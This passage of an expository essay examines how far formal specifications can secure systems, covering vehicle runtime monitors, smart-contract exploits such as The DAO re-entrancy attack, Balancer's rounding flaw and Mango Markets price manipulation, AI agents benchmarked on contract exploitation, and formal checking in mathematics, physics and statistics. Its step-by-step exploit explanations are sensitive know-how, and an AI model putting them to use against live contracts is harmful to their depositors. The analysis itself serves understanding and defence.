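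Researchers have therefore concentrated on properties that they can state. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys several. One is robustness, which means that small changes to an image do not change the network's answer. This guards against attacks in which slight alterations make a network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A robust network can still be wrong, for example if it misses a pedestrian in an image and in every slightly altered version of it.

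Another method, conformal prediction, produces a set of possible labels for each image, such as "pedestrian or cyclist". Engineers use labelled images to adjust the size of these sets until they contain the right label with a chosen frequency, say 95%. The guarantee is an average over images like those used for the adjustment, so the sets could contain the right label much less often for pedestrians at night.

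Another kind of specification requires an object's labels to be consistent with each other, for example by forbidding the labels "traffic light" and "turning left" on the same object. This catches some mistakes, but it would miss a child labelled as a parked car, because "car" and "parked" are consistent.

### Monitors and backup controllers

Since models and perception can be wrong, engineers often add a runtime monitor and a simpler backup controller. Dalrymple and colleagues want similar components for guaranteed safe AI. Ammann proposes certifying the main controller, monitor and backup as one system, so that the main controller can be an unverified AI. The monitor lets the AI act only while the backup could still bring the machine to safety, and otherwise switches control to the backup. The proof needs to cover only the monitor, the backup and the switch between controllers.

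The monitor must switch to the backup early enough for the backup to work. Suppose the car on the wet road starts braking 100 metres from the obstacle, and the monitor then detects that it is slowing at 3 m/s² instead of 6. By then no backup can help, because the car needed 150 metres to stop. The system would have had to measure the road's grip beforehand or assume the worst case. If the backup's proof assumes 3 m/s² and the backup takes half a second to engage, the monitor must hand over control at least 165 metres from the obstacle. A car whose sensors reach only 75 metres ahead would have to stay below about 20 m/s (71 km/h).

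Such a system still depends on its sensors. In Warsaw, a monitor that read the same shock absorbers would have wrongly indicated, as the software did, that the aircraft had not landed. The backup also needs a safe action to take. A car can usually stop safely, although not on a level crossing, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. On the Iberian grid, relays that disconnected power plants to protect them helped bring down the rest of the system.

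The backup also needs its own model. On ice the car might brake at only 1 m/s² and need 450 metres to stop, so a backup proven safe assuming 3 m/s² would fail there, as the original controller did in the rain.

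## Smart contracts and their exploited gaps

A smart contract is a program that holds money and pays it out according to its own code. It runs on a blockchain, a public ledger with identical copies on many computers, and people use smart contracts to lend, exchange and bet cryptocurrency. Most of what matters to a smart contract is already inside the computer, so it avoids physical complications such as wet roads and faulty sensors. Smart contracts are something like a natural experiment in relying on a formal text alone, because their terms are entirely in code, strangers can get rich by finding a mistake, and the losses are public.

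A shared wallet is a very simple smart contract. It stores a balance for each depositor and has two functions. "Deposit" adds the money received to the sender's balance. "Withdraw" pays money out and lowers the balance by the same amount. Anyone can call either function, and no employee has to approve the payment.

The obvious safety property is that the wallet can always pay everyone:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ H

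where the b's are the depositors' balances and H is the money the wallet holds. The proof is short. Both sides are zero when the wallet is new. A deposit of 10 coins raises both sides by 10, and a withdrawal of 10 lowers both by 10. Nothing else changes either side, so the property holds after any sequence of transactions. Unlike a proof about traffic, this one doesn't have to limit what other people might do, because the two functions are the only things they can do to the wallet.

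### What a derivatives contract can hand to code

Banks wondered early on how much of an ordinary financial contract could work like this. *Smart Contracts and Distributed Ledger* (2017), by the derivatives trade association ISDA and the law firm Linklaters, divides a contract's clauses into operational and non-operational ones. Stein and Nonaka's *ISDA Releases Whitepaper Regarding Legal Perspectives on Smart Contracts* describes operational clauses as conditional logical statements and non-operational clauses as those that define the wider legal relationship between the parties.

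Payments are the clearest operational case. Suppose two banks agree to swap interest payments on $10 million. One pays a fixed 4% a year and the other pays a market rate, which turns out to be 4.5%. For a quarter of a year, the second bank owes the first

$10,000,000 × (0.045 − 0.04) × 0.25 = $12,500.

A program can calculate a payment and make it, but it can't do the same with a duty to act in good faith. The OTC Space's *The Collision of the Law and Technology* reports that, according to the ISDA paper, wording such as "good faith" and "commercially reasonable" is not easy to encode in any language. CoinDesk (2017) reports that the paper predicted people would use self-executing contracts only in particular instances.

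Better drafting wouldn't remove these clauses. Suppose a contract requires one bank to choose a substitute in a commercially reasonable manner if the market rate stops being published. To write a formula instead, the drafters would have to anticipate why the rate would disappear and what else would be available. The vague wording leaves the choice to the bank, which will know both when it has to choose.

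Some operational clauses are also easy to code but unwise to automate. A contract may let a bank end the swap if the other side misses a payment. If a public holiday delayed the payment, the bank might prefer to wait a day, but a program that ended the swap automatically would take away that choice.

Most swaps presumably finish without anyone invoking good faith, so the parties rely almost entirely on the operational clauses from day to day. The other clauses matter when something unexpected happens. Many smart contracts on public blockchains have only the operational part, and their record shows what happens without the other clauses. In some failures, the code violated a property that anyone would have written down. In others, the code met its specification, but the specification left something out. In a third group of cases, every rule was followed and people still disagree about whether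 anyone did wrong.

### The DAO: code that broke an obvious rule

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. In June 2016 an attacker drained roughly $60 million from it, according to Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026).

The method is called re-entrancy, and the shared wallet can illustrate it. Suppose the wallet holds 100 coins, 10 of which belong to the attacker, and that a full withdrawal works in this order:

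1. Look up the caller's balance.
2. Send the caller that amount.
3. Set the caller's balance to zero.

On Ethereum the caller can be another smart contract, and receiving money can trigger its code. The attacker writes a contract that responds to a payment by calling "withdraw" again. The wallet hasn't reached step 3, so the attacker's balance is still 10, and the wallet sends another 10 coins. That payment triggers another call. After ten payments the wallet is empty, although the other depositors' balances still add up to 90.

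In the DAO's slightly more complicated version, investors could leave by moving their share into a new fund. The contract moved the share, paid the investor any rewards due and only then cleared the balance. The reward payment triggered the attacker's code, which called the exit function again before the balance was cleared, so the contract calculated the same share each time. *Analysis of the DAO exploit* (Daian, 2016) is an early technical reconstruction of the attack.

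Swapping steps 2 and 3 fixes the wallet, because the balance is then already zero when the second call is made. Quantstamp's *What is a Re-Entrancy Attack?* points out that The DAO could also have used one of Ethereum's more restrictive payment functions, which allow the recipient's code too little computation to call back.

The short proof about the wallet would have missed this flaw because it treated a withdrawal as one step. The attacker's code can run during the withdrawal, after the contract sends the money but before it updates the balance. A correct proof has to allow for this, so it needs an accurate model of the machine that runs the contract, even though no physics is involved.

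Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), a blog post from the day of the attack, called the problem well known and cited an earlier audit that had identified it. But it was harder to avoid than it looked. A month later, Hacking Distributed's *Reentrancy Woes in Smart Contracts* (2016) described a token contract of only 31 lines that checked its invariants, the properties that should always hold, at the start of each function. An attacker could still begin a withdrawal, which lowered the contract's record of its holdings, and then deposit the same money before the withdrawal finished. The contract then held more than its record showed, and the attacker could take the excess.

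On 20 July 2016, Ethereum's users adopted a change to the blockchain, known as a hard fork, that reversed the theft even though the fund's code had allowed it. Evidently most of them thought the fund had a requirement that its code had failed to meet.

### Balancer: a property nobody had written down

By 2025 the developers of large contracts often paid for audits and formal proofs. Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange, had both. On 3 November 2025 attackers drained more than $100 million from it across nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the total at over $125 million, including losses at projects that had copied Balancer's code, and recoveries at about $45 million.

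A Balancer pool holds several kinds of token, and users swap one for another at prices set by a formula. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) traces the attack to a single rounding step. When a user asked for a certain amount of a token, the pool converted that amount into a common unit, rounded it down and then calculated what the user owed. The user therefore paid for slightly less than they received. The programmers knew about the rounding and wrote in a code comment that its impact "is expected to be minimal".

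The rounding was normally negligible. Suppose the smallest piece of a token is worth 1.1 common units. A user who takes 9 billion pieces gains less than one unit from the rounding, but a user who takes only 9 pieces pays 9 units instead of 9.9, a discount of about 9%.

The attackers first removed nearly all the tokens from a pool. They paid for these with shares they didn't have, which Balancer allowed as long as they settled the debt by the end. With so little left, the rounding errors were large enough to lower the pool's calculated value. This made shares cheap, so the attackers could buy enough to settle their debt and keep the remaining tokens.

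Several firms had examined Balancer's code. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security firm OpenZeppelin, report that their firm audited earlier versions, from before the flaw existed. Certora reviewed the pools in question in 2022, both by hand and with its automated prover. It proved two properties:

- The users' shares never add up to more than the total number of shares.
- Nobody can create new shares without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

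These properties are sensible and resemble the one about the shared wallet, but they don't protect the value of the shares. Suppose a pool has 100 shares and $1,000 of assets, and an attacker reduces the assets to $100. Both properties still hold, because the users' shares add up to 100 and nobody has created new ones, but each share is now worth $1 instead of $10.

Certora has since identified two properties that would have ruled this out. One is that swapping a token for another and back again never leaves the user with more than they started with. The other is that no operation lowers the value of a share, or

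assets after / shares after ≥ assets before / shares before.

In the example this fails because 1 is less than 10. Both properties are short and use only arithmetic. As with the voltage rise on the Iberian grid, the missing requirement was easy to formalize once someone thought of it.

Thinking of the right property in 2022 might not have been enough to find the flaw. Certora had replaced some of the pool's arithmetic with simpler functions to make the proofs manageable, so a prover might have confirmed the property for arithmetic that didn't contain the flaw. Certora now warns that such simplifications can hide small rounding errors. For Balancer's next version, it proved the property about swapping back and forth, but again only for simplified pools. It added ordinary tests where the calculations were too complex to prove anything, and it acknowledges that the property doesn't rule out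 every exploit.

The two security firms draw somewhat different lessons. Certora says the code broke a common rule of thumb, to round in favour of the pool and not the user. On that account, Balancer's failure looks more like The DAO's, since the programmers broke a familiar rule that nobody had put in the formal specification. Trail of Bits considers the rule insufficient and wants developers to document and test a comprehensive set of invariants. This is good advice, but developers cannot confirm that the set is comprehensive.

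### Mango Markets: every rule followed

Nobody seriously argues that Balancer's pools were meant to lose their assets. Mango Markets, a platform that used smart contracts for trading and loans, is a harder case. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from it and called this a "successful and legal trading strategy", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

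Suppose a platform lends people up to half the market value of the tokens they put up as collateral:

loan ≤ ½ × number of tokens × market price

Suppose someone deposits 100 tokens, worth $1 each, as collateral on a lending platform. They push the price up to $10 by trading with themselves, which is feasible if few other people trade the token. Their collateral now counts as $1,000, so they borrow $500. The price falls back to $1 and they never repay. The loan was within the platform's limit when they took it out, but the platform is left $400 short because the collateral is worth only $100.

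Eisenberg did this on a much larger scale. He traded with himself to raise the price of MNGO, Mango's own token, and borrowed against contracts whose value depended on that price.

A platform can make the trick harder by using the average price over the past day. If the price is $10 for ten minutes and $1 the rest of the time, the average is only about $1.06, and the borrower gets $53. But the average falls slowly when the price really collapses. If the token has traded at $10 for a long time and then drops to $1, the average an hour later is still about $9.63. Someone could buy 100 tokens for $100 and borrow $481 against them. Using the lower of the current price and the average closes both gaps, but still fails against someone rich enough to hold the price up all day. All these rules are formal, but they only approximate what the lenders care about, which is how much the tokens would fetch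 if the platform had to sell them.

So Mango's specification, like Balancer's, could have been better. The difference is that people disputed whether Eisenberg had broken any agreement at all. A jury convicted him in 2024 of wire fraud, commodities fraud and market manipulation. But on 23 May 2025 a federal judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions, as TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* reports. (Eisenberg had by then returned $67 million in a settlement.)

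On the wire fraud charge, the judge held that Eisenberg had not misrepresented anything. Mango had no terms of service, and there was no evidence that its "borrow" function obliged anyone to repay. The button could have been labelled "access collateral" instead. Eisenberg also had not lied about the value of his collateral, because the platform measured it automatically.

Prosecutors have appealed. They argue that the button's label, "borrow," itself conveys an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and maintain a minimum "health ratio" until they repaid the loan. They add that people controlled the software and could pause it, as they did after the exploit. The two sides largely agree on what the code did but disagree about whether the agreement consisted of the code alone or also included the guide and the ordinary meaning of "borrow."

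The ruling doesn't make everything that code permits lawful. Law360's *3 rulings show hurdles to proving market manipulation fraud* (2025), an analysis by lawyers, explains that the court considered Mango's functions relevant to what happened on Mango, but judged the trades on other platforms, which had moved the price, by their effect on the wider market.

A second judge reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. Anton and James Peraire-Bueno had made about $25 million in 12 seconds by tricking automated trading programs on Ethereum, and their first trial had ended with a deadlocked jury. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them because the government had not proved any material misrepresentation. Clarke described Ethereum as a highly adversarial environment with no terms of use, and accepted that the scheme may have frustrated the spirit of the system's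 design. She expressly did not decide whether the brothers' conduct was "right or moral".

But a month earlier, a Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a cybersecurity consultant of stealing more than $53 million from another exchange, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*. He too had argued that he did nothing malicious with the exchange's code, according to Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*.

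According to the principle that "code is law", anything a smart contract allows is permitted. These verdicts support that principle only partly at best, and the people who run blockchains don't consistently follow it. DL News notes that the Gnosis blockchain hard forked after the Balancer attack to recover $9 million, much as Ethereum had done after The DAO.

### Contracts that depend on outside facts

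A smart contract can read only what is on its blockchain. If a payment depends on anything else, such as a share price or an election result, a service called an oracle has to supply that information. A proof about the contract can then show only that the payment is correct if the oracle's information is correct.

In 2025 the betting platform Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July. The rules said that a consensus of credible reporting would settle the question. In June he went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news organisations called a suit. Trading in the market went on to exceed $200 million. Polymarket used an oracle called UMA, in which anyone can propose an answer and holders of the UMA token vote if someone disputes it. The voters decided he had not worn a suit, and people who had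 bet that he would were furious.

The contract itself worked. A prover could confirm that it pays a fixed amount for each winning bet and never pays out more than it took in, but neither property depends on what a suit is. Polymarket could have defined a suit by its lapels and buttons, but someone would still have had to check the jacket against that definition. People who had bet on the answer could also hold tokens and vote on it, which created a conflict of interest.

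### Automated tools and AI agents

Re-entrancy is a mistake in almost any contract, so a tool can search for it without knowing what the contract is for. Most exploitable bugs are mistakes only in relation to what a particular contract should do. *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts* (Zhang et al., 2023) studied 516 vulnerabilities from 2021 and 2022 and found that the automated tools of the time could not detect about 80% of the exploitable ones. Many involved faulty accounting or prices that an attacker could manipulate, and the tools had no specification of the contract's intended behavior to check against.

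The 80% figure is therefore better evidence that specifications were missing than that nobody could have written them. Balancer's flaw also depended on the purpose of the pools, yet either of two short properties would have ruled it out.

AI agents may do better because they can read a contract and infer its purpose. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) collected 541 real exploits and gave agents access to the blockchain as it stood at the time. The best scores were 37.5% for detecting the vulnerability, 43.7% for exploiting it and 23.4% for repairing it. On the 200 cases in the exploitation test, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 extracted $57.4 million from copies of the contracts, at a cost of $2.39 per case, or about $480 in total. Current agents would probably score higher, since more capable models have appeared. But the incidents were already public, and the models may have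 learned about some of them in training.

An earlier benchmark, EVMBench, used 120 vulnerabilities from code that auditors had reviewed in competitions. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), EVMBench's main conclusion was that agents had more trouble finding flaws than repairing or exploiting them. This doesn't fit well with the low repair scores in CyberChainBench, but the two benchmarks' contracts and tests may be too different to compare.

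EVMBench grades exploitation with a program that checks changes on the blockchain, such as whether the attacker's balance has grown. For repair, the original tests must still pass and the known exploit must fail. For detection, a language model has to judge whether the agent's report describes the real vulnerabilities. An attacker's goal has a nearly perfect formal specification, since a successful theft leaves more money in the account. A defender has to prevent every theft without breaking anything that users rely on, and the tests cover only part of that. Reinforcement learning may therefore work better for teaching AI to attack contracts than to defend them.

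### Why exploited contracts are a biased sample

Every incident in CyberChainBench is a successful attack. The collection can show how contracts fail but not how often, because it leaves out contracts that ran for years without trouble.

Counting the verified contracts among the victims can't show how well formal verification works, because developers are more likely to pay for proofs when a contract holds a lot of money, and attackers prefer those contracts too. Suppose attackers exploit 10 of 1,000 verified contracts and 500 of 100,000 unverified ones. The verified contracts then have twice the exploit rate, 1% compared with 0.5%. If each verified contract attracts fifty times as many attempts as an unverified one, however, an attempt against it is twenty-five times less likely to succeed.

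The records also over-represent failures that make someone rich. A bug that permanently freezes everyone's money might cost users as much as a theft, but there is no attacker's profit to record. A contract that slightly overcharges each user may go unnoticed.

People mostly put agreements on a blockchain when they can express the terms in code, as they can with loans, swaps and bets. They generally can't do this with an employment contract that includes a duty of good faith, so even a complete list of exploits would provide little evidence about how well such a contract would work as code.

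## Which parts of scientific research can be formally checked

Most scientific papers make claims about things outside the paper, whereas nearly everything relevant to a smart contract is on its blockchain. Programs can check much of the work when researchers derive consequences from a theory, compute numbers or report statistics. But measurements, and inferences from data about how the world works, depend on facts that no program can look up.

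### Derivation in mathematics

Mathematics consists almost entirely of derivation, so formal checking has gone furthest there. Lean can check every step of a proof, so the weak point is the statement of the theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

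Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can have a valid proof.

The largest test of formal checking so far is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups are the ones that don't break down into smaller groups, and the theorem lists all the finite ones: 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which turned the proof into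 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, or about one every 440 pages. The most substantial concerned a key step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) reports that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reaches the theorem by another route. This is fairly reassuring about human mathematics, because the errors went unnoticed for decades without making the final result false.

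Lean doesn't check that the theorem lists the groups mathematicians have in mind. Xena reports that the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, and that nobody seems to have checked these definitions carefully by hand. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works. If a definition described the wrong group, a real simple group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But this argument rules out only omissions. If a definition were loose enough to let in extra groups, "every finite simple group is on the list" would still be true, and easier to prove.

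OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 provides only weak evidence that Lean helps prevent errors. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, and the three that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had none. But if errors were equally common in both groups, three independent errors would all fall among the manuscripts without code about 17% of the time (0.55³), and one shared sign error is hardly three independent events.

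A paper's Lean code may also specify only part of its results, so having code doesn't mean that Lean has checked the main claim. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and finds that for about 38 of them, the code does not state the main theorem. For instance, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

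Formal checking also faces practical obstacles. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check it and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores from Anthropic. Lean has also had a soundness bug. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians at Harvard, recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, with experts in each subject guiding the libraries of definitions.

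### The Yang–Mills proof

In the same month, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies physicists' account of electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a physics blog post, explains that physicists had used the theory for decades with well-tested approximations and simulations, but nobody had written down the exact quantum theory as a set of axioms and proved them consistent. OpenAI's proof does this for the pure theory, which includes the force-carrying particles but no matter for them to act on.

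OpenAI gave its proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists to five outside experts, led by the Nobel prizewinner David Gross. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer can settle whether the proof is valid. The hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. An existence theorem shows only that something with the listed properties exists, so if the list is too short, that thing may not be the one people wanted. The theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The experts wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them.

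In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues described checking that the Lean definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. This took five specialists several weeks, for a theory that physicists have studied since 1954. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on, a fault in a scientific paper that no proof checker detects.

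The proof settles a mathematical question but adds very little to the evidence that Yang–Mills theory describes nature, because physicists already had that evidence from experiments.

### Physical assumptions in Lean

People have also formalized ordinary physics and chemistry. Maxwell Bobbin, Tyler Josephson and colleagues (2024), in *Formalizing chemical physics using the Lean theorem prover*, began with Langmuir's theory of how gas sticks to a surface. Let p be the pressure and θ the share of the surface that gas molecules cover. Langmuir assumed that molecules land at a rate a × p × (1 − θ), because they can stick only to bare surface, and leave at a rate d × θ. When the two rates are equal,

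θ = Kp / (1 + Kp), where K = a/d.

Lean can check this algebra completely. It also requires conditions that chemists take for granted, such as that d is not zero, since the derivation divides by it. Using Lean led Bobbin and colleagues to add constraints that the original papers had not stated. They then formalized a theory in which gas builds up in layers, whose derivation sums the infinite series 1 + x + x² + … . The usual formula for that sum, 1/(1 − x), is correct only if x is between −1 and 1, so the formal version must include that condition.

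The two rate laws are assumptions. They are plausible if every site on the surface is alike, each holds one molecule, and neighbouring molecules do not interact. Real surfaces can violate all of these conditions, and Lean cannot check whether a given surface meets them.

PhysLean, an open library started by the physicist Joseph Tooby-Smith, covers topics from electromagnetism to the Higgs field. It often states physical assumptions as definitions. For example, the library can define the energy of a quantum oscillator, an idealised vibrating object, and then prove that the oscillator's energy levels are evenly spaced. The levels of a real vibrating molecule get closer together as the energy rises, so the theorem is true but describes the molecule only approximately.

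It is safer to write such assumptions as conditions of a particular theorem than as axioms, though people loosely call them axioms. Lean can prove anything from two axioms that contradict each other, which ruins every result that uses them. A contradiction between the conditions of a theorem makes only that theorem worthless.

Some of the best derivations in physics could not pass a proof checker, which requires a proof of every step. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) describes how Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher studied phase transitions, such as the point where a magnet loses its magnetism. They could not solve the problem in three dimensions, so they solved it in 4 − ε dimensions and then set ε to 1, even though the method works best when ε is small. Lean could check the algebra but not the last step, which physicists accept because the results agree well with experiments. Robert Laughlin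 similarly won a Nobel Prize for explaining an effect involving huge numbers of electrons by guessing a formula with the right symmetry.

### Computation with guaranteed bounds

Computers round numbers, so a long calculation can drift from the right answer without warning. One remedy is interval arithmetic, in which the program keeps a lower and an upper limit for every quantity. It always rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the true value must lie between them.

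Suppose someone needs the area under the curve e^(−x²) between x = 0 and x = 1. This is a version of the bell curve, and there is no elementary formula for the area. Divide it into four strips, each 0.25 wide. The curve only falls between 0 and 1, so each strip's area is at most its width times the height at its left edge, and at least its width times the height at its right edge. The heights at the five edges are about 1, 0.939, 0.779, 0.570 and 0.368, so

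0.66 ≤ area ≤ 0.83.

The upper and lower bounds are crude but certain. With n strips, they are about 0.632/n apart, so a thousand strips narrow the gap to less than 0.001. A proof checker can confirm every step, including the claim that the curve is always decreasing.

Bounds of this kind settled Kepler's conjecture, which is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, but it relied on so much computing that the referees, after years of work, would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. In 2014, Hales and colleagues finished a version in which proof checkers confirmed everything, including hundreds of numerical inequalities.

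Most scientific computing has no such guarantee. The usual test for a simulation of air flowing over a wing is whether the answer settles as the program divides space more finely, which is the test that Tan's wing spar failed. Passing the test is good evidence, but it doesn't bound the error. Even a bound would cover only the error in solving the equations, which may leave out something about the air.

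### Well-defined problems with wrong answers

An easier way to check a calculation is to compare it with a known answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test AI agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems collected from experts. A leading specialist could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. Each problem has an answer that is easy to verify and hard to guess.

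They asked for numbers wherever they could, because a program may not recognise that two formulas are equivalent. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about a rope tied around three balls, for which a model gave the tension as P/(3√6) and the answer key had √6P/18. These are equal, but the grading program gave the model no credit.

With access to the web, the best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first seemed to get nearly 90% of the TheoPhysEval problems right. According to Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, the researchers then gave the model the experts' solutions and asked it to find its errors. It identified mistakes in the experts' solutions instead. The experts had in fact made those mistakes, and after they corrected them, the model's score was 49 out of 50.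 The remaining problem involved a play on words in the question. Andreas Karch, who had written one of the faulty solutions, now has the model look for errors in his old papers, at a rate of about one a day.

These problems were about as well defined as physics problems get. The answer key served as a formal specification, and a program could instantly compare a submission with it. But the key was wrong, and the comparison could only show that two answers differed, not which was right. A formal derivation would settle which was right, but someone would first have to formalize the relevant physics in Lean. Chandra and colleagues also discovered after the final runs that they had not fully specified the conventions for two of their questions, so more than one answer was defensible.

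Other collections were worse. Ansari and colleagues had physicists audit CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems on the theory of materials. They repaired 29 problems and discarded one, and the score of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then rose from 61% to 87%. Some of the repairs to these collections added an assumption without which the problem had no definite answer.

Audits like these tend to slightly overstate the models' accuracy. Chandra and colleagues rechecked only the answers on which Astra disagreed with the experts, so a mistake that the model shared with an expert would have counted as correct. For four of their six collections, Ansari and colleagues likewise audited only questions that a model had failed.

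Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a verifiable answer comes late in the scientific process. A physicist first has to construct a theory, choose a question to ask about it, and turn that question into something people can calculate. The test began after these steps were complete.

### Statistical reporting

Statistics in published papers often have to satisfy simple arithmetic, which a program can check without seeing the data. The program Statcheck does this for p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect, and researchers in many fields call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

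Psychologists usually report a statistical test in a fixed format, such as "t(28) = 2.20, p = .04". The program statcheck finds such passages in an article, recalculates p from the other two numbers, and compares the result with the reported p. Here it gets about 0.036, which rounds to 0.04, so the report is consistent. Statcheck would flag "p = .01" as an inconsistency and "p = .06" as a gross inconsistency, because 0.06 and the recalculated value are on opposite sides of 0.05.

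Michèle Nuijten and colleagues (2016), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology*, ran the program on more than 250,000 p-values from eight psychology journals published between 1985 and 2013. Half of the articles with usable results had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency that might have affected a conclusion. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant. That could be a sign of bias, though the program can't show whether an error was deliberate. It can also flag correct results, such as p-values that researchers properly adjusted because they ran many tests.

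The GRIM test is simpler still. Suppose 20 people each give a whole-number rating from 1 to 7, and an article reports that their average was 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives an average of 69/20 = 3.45, and 70 gives 70/20 = 3.50, so an average of 3.47 is impossible.

With 20 people, an average can have only 20 of the 100 endings from .00 to .99, so the test would catch about 80% of averages with random decimals. It catches fewer as the group grows, and none once there are 100 people, because every ending is then possible.

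In *The GRIM Test*, Nicholas Brown and James Heathers (2017) examined 260 psychology articles and could test 71 of them. Of these, 36 had at least one impossible average, and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received it for nine. All nine of those articles contained at least one reporting error.

GRIM shows only that the reported numbers can't all be true together, so an impossible average doesn't prove fraud, or even that the average is wrong. If one of the 20 people in the example skipped the question, the other 19 could have given ratings that add up to 66, and 66/19 is 3.47. The average would then be right, and the mistake would be in the reported number of people.

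Both programs check only whether a report is internally consistent, so somebody who invented 20 ratings and averaged them correctly would pass. The published error rates are specific to psychology, where a standard format and whole-number ratings make articles unusually easy to check. These rates are therefore a poor guide to how often physicists or doctors make such mistakes.

### From the instrument to the world

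In 2011 the OPERA physics collaboration reported that particles called neutrinos, travelling about 730 kilometres from Switzerland to Italy, had arrived some 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The effect was far too large to be due to chance. The main cause was a badly connected fibre-optic cable in the timing system. Neither Statcheck nor a formal proof of every line in the analysis would have found the error, because the recorded times did not match the actual times. Physicists could have specified how the cable had to be connected, and a program could then have checked readings from a sensor on the connector. But the sensor might also have been faulty, so someone would eventually have to inspect the equipment.

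Many measurements may also fail to measure what they are meant to. A happiness questionnaire may give the same person the same score each time without measuring happiness. A program can check how well the questionnaire's items agree with each other, but they might agree because they all measure how cheerful people like to appear.

The standard formula for a poll's margin of error is a theorem, but it applies only to random samples. Before the 1936 US presidential election, the *Literary Digest* magazine received more than two million replies to a poll and predicted that Alf Landon would easily beat Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won with 61% of the vote. For a random sample of that size, the formula gives a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the magazine's sample wasn't random. The people the magazine wrote to were better off than most voters, and those who disliked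 Roosevelt were more likely to reply.

A program could have compared the replies with the census and shown that too many came from car owners. But this kind of check only finds differences in characteristics that someone has recorded. It would have missed that Roosevelt's opponents were more eager to reply, because no census records how eager people are to answer a poll.

Causal claims need an assumption that the data can't supply. Suppose a pill has no effect, and that 2% of fit people and 10% of unfit people have a heart attack whether or not they take it. If 80% of those who take the pill are fit, but only 20% of the others are, then the two groups' rates are

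0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6% and 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%.

Suppose a pill seems to prevent more than half of all heart attacks, but the effect disappears when fit people are compared only with fit people, and unfit only with unfit. The well-developed mathematics of causal diagrams determines when such an adjustment gives the right answer, and a program can apply it, but somebody has to draw the diagram. The adjustment is right if fitness is the only thing that affects both who takes the pill and who has a heart attack. If wealth also affects both and nobody recorded it, the answer will be wrong even though the proof is valid.

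Doctors made this kind of mistake about hormone replacement therapy, which seemed in observational studies to protect women from heart disease. In 2002 a large randomised trial of one common treatment found a somewhat higher risk instead. Assigning treatments at random removes the need to list every common cause, because nothing about the patients can influence which treatment they get. The conclusion then rests on much better assumptions, though they are still about what people did. The staff must have followed the random assignments, and the patients who dropped out must not have differed from those who stayed.

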